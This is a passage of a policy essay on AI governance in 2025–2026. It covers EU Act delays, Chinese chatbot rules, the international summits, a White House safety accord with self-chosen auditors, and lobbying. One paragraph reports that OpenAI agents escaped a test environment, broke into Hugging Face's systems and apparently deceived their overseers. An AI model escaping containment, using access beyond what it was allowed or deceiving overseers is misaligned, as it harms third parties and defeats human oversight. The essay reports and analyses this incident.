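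The Act's heaviest duties, on high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year delay. In November the Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027 for most of these systems, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The companies had the stronger argument, since a maker cannot easily show that it meets a standard nobody has written. But industry experts do much of the work in the bodies that write the standards, so making the duties depend on finished standards can delay them for a long time.

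### China's controls and its planned law

Since August 2023, a Chinese company has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a chatbot to the public. The regulator can refuse the filing, so it is effectively a licence. But the tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers, and a company that uses a model only internally does not have to take them.

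China has no general law on AI. The government put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025 and worked through narrower rules. In November 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the economic planning agency wanted to speed up legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could cover training as well as release, which Russell and the IDAIS scientists have wanted since the meeting at Ditchley Park. The government has not published the text that will determine whether they do.

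### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, and the word "safety" became less prominent over time. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The red-lines campaign cites this as proof that companies accept the idea of red lines. But each company chose its own level and could change it later.

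At the Paris summit in February 2025, which was about "action", the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The later summit in New Delhi was the first of these summits to be held in a developing country (Keating, 2026, *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called there for responsible rules and wider access to the technology, a balance that Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, described as careful. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration, but the American delegate said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

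At an event for policymakers there, Russell separated two problems: researchers have to find out how to build safe systems, and governments have to make sure that nobody builds unsafe ones. He argued that the second needs international agreement because the harm crosses borders. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that a small state cannot dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but it can test them. She compared the work with air traffic control, where officials set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research and simulation. Her Malaysian colleague, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have little effect unless an agency can enforce them, as Digital Watch recorded.

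The most practical idea for an international body came from Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD. He described a common system for reporting AI incidents, similar to the way aviation authorities share accident reports, that might one day grow into a response centre. Unlike the organisation Russell had in mind in 2023, it could not forbid anything. But countries that will not accept a regulator may still want to know what went wrong in laboratories elsewhere. The next summit will be in Switzerland.

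### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about the superintelligence that Russell wanted to prohibit. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which had by then merged with SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits and supervision by their boards.

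The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. Each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for internal controls and reviews by the boards follow in January. Companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines.

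The pause letter called for outside audits, and Russell endorsed them again in the Senate. Under the accord, the company chooses its auditor. Suppose nine auditors in ten would notice a serious fault in a model. A company that had to take whichever auditor a regulator sent would be caught nine times in ten, while one free to choose could look for the auditor who would miss the fault. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent.

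Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The task force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. But its purpose includes preventing too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so a licensing system would be surprising.

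### The red-lines deadline

Governments will not meet the red-lines call's deadline of the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not announced a draft agreement or a way to enforce one. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, rejected global governance of AI in February.

A few of the lines the campaign gives as examples already exist separately. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO at the time adopted a recommendation that opposes social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. The EU bans social scoring, and its rule is the only one of these with a penalty, which applies only to systems that affect people in the EU. Talks on autonomous weapons continue but have not produced a ban. No international agreement covers self-replication, the line Russell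 has mentioned most often.

The deadline was probably still useful. Without one, officials can always tell campaigners that talks are going well, but a missed deadline makes the failure plain. However, because this one passed without any consequence, officials will find the next one easier to ignore.

### Why governments did what they did

A good explanation has to cover why governments that had shown little interest in AI safety began to act, and why they mostly chose weak measures.

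Public opinion explains neither very well, because it hardly moved. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans in one survey supported a pause. In the poll released with the superintelligence statement, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. Voters polled in February 2026 preferred human control to speed by eight to one. If majorities this large decided policy, Congress would have passed a law by 2024. Politicians know that voters can hold a view for years without choosing a candidate because of it.

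The later polls also come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was campaigning on the question. Its *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. When the choice is between keeping humans in charge and fast, lightly regulated AI, the first has an obvious advantage. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also overstated the earlier result when he said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That poll had found that 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development, so the other 95 per cent must include people who were unsure or wanted something else.

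Incidents better explain the timing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports a discussion in which the computer scientist Diyi Yang stressed that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. The political scientist Rob Reich was more troubled by what looked like deliberate deception and thought there was "genuine cause for concern". About ten weeks later, the administration was hosting a safety accord, though its vice-president had previously mocked worries about safety.

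The order of events is consistent with the break-in having changed minds in the White House, but does not prove that it did. The models had also become much more capable since the Paris summit, and that alone might have changed some minds. The break-in cannot explain the EU's Act or California's law, since both came before it. ChatGPT had roughly the same effect on the EU that the break-in may have had on Washington.

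Company lobbying explains much more about the content. California comes close to an experiment, because two bills had the same senator, the same governor and the same scientists in favour. SB 1047 included compulsory audits, a shutdown duty and the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and large investors opposed it. SB 53 had none of these provisions and became law. Other things changed between the two bills, notably the publication of a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice, which also recommended starting with transparency. But most of the provisions that were dropped were ones that companies had fought.

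The companies have also spent heavily on elections. In 2025 investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposed strict state laws. Less money has gone to the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements.

Rivalry with China reinforces the companies' case, because they can present any limit as helping China. Panellists at Stanford said that competition between the two countries, and between companies, makes a simple pause hard to imagine. Fear of China explains why Washington will not accept a pause or an international regulator, but not why there is no agency. Congress has not even passed a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which would not slow American research. China, meanwhile, has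 regulated its chatbots more tightly than the United States while trying to catch up.

Russell and his allies had been asking for outside audits, incident reports and published safety plans for years before any government adopted them, so officials who wanted to act after a shock had proposals ready to use. These proposals were not only theirs. Audits are an obvious idea, and Amodei had recommended them at the same hearing as Russell. No government has adopted the most distinctive parts of Russell's plan, such as proof before release, automatic removal and chips that will not run unsafe software. Scientists seem to have had more influence on which problems officials discuss than on how strong the rules are.

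### Large firms and useful work

Critics of such rules have two main complaints: they protect large companies from small ones, and they delay things that people need.

The first criticism is mostly about fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, that is a fifth of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Both California bills addressed this by covering only expensive models or large developers. The White House accord is more open to the criticism. Six of the richest companies in the industry are helping to define adequate controls and audits, and if the government later makes the commitments binding on everyone, their competitors will have to meet standards that suited those six. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Russell endorsed, includes a principle against this kind of influence.

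Russell answers that whoever creates the danger should bear the burden, whether the developer is large or small. On superintelligence, he asks whether adequate safety measures are "too much to ask". This is a good answer where the danger is extreme, because a start-up that could build a superintelligence would be no safer for being small. It is less convincing for the ordinary chatbots that his 2023 rules would also have removed, because the harm they do is limited and competition does some good.

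The complaint about delay is harder to dismiss, because delay does real harm even when nobody can name the victims. If a rule holds up a medical AI for a year, and the AI would have saved 100,000 lives in that time, the rule would have to reduce the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in 80,000 to save as many lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is several per cent will find a reduction that small easy to believe in, but Andrew Ng will not.

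Russell and the other signatories of the superintelligence statement want companies to keep building controllable tools for particular problems in medicine, energy and education, and to forgo only the general machine that outperforms everyone. Much useful AI is already specialised in this way, including programs that predict the shapes of proteins. But since 2023 general models have taken over many jobs that once needed specialised ones, and companies improve coding and research assistants largely by making the underlying model more capable at everything. A regulator would have to decide when an assistant had become the kind of machine the signatories want banned, and the companies selling it would have a strong incentive to argue that it had not.
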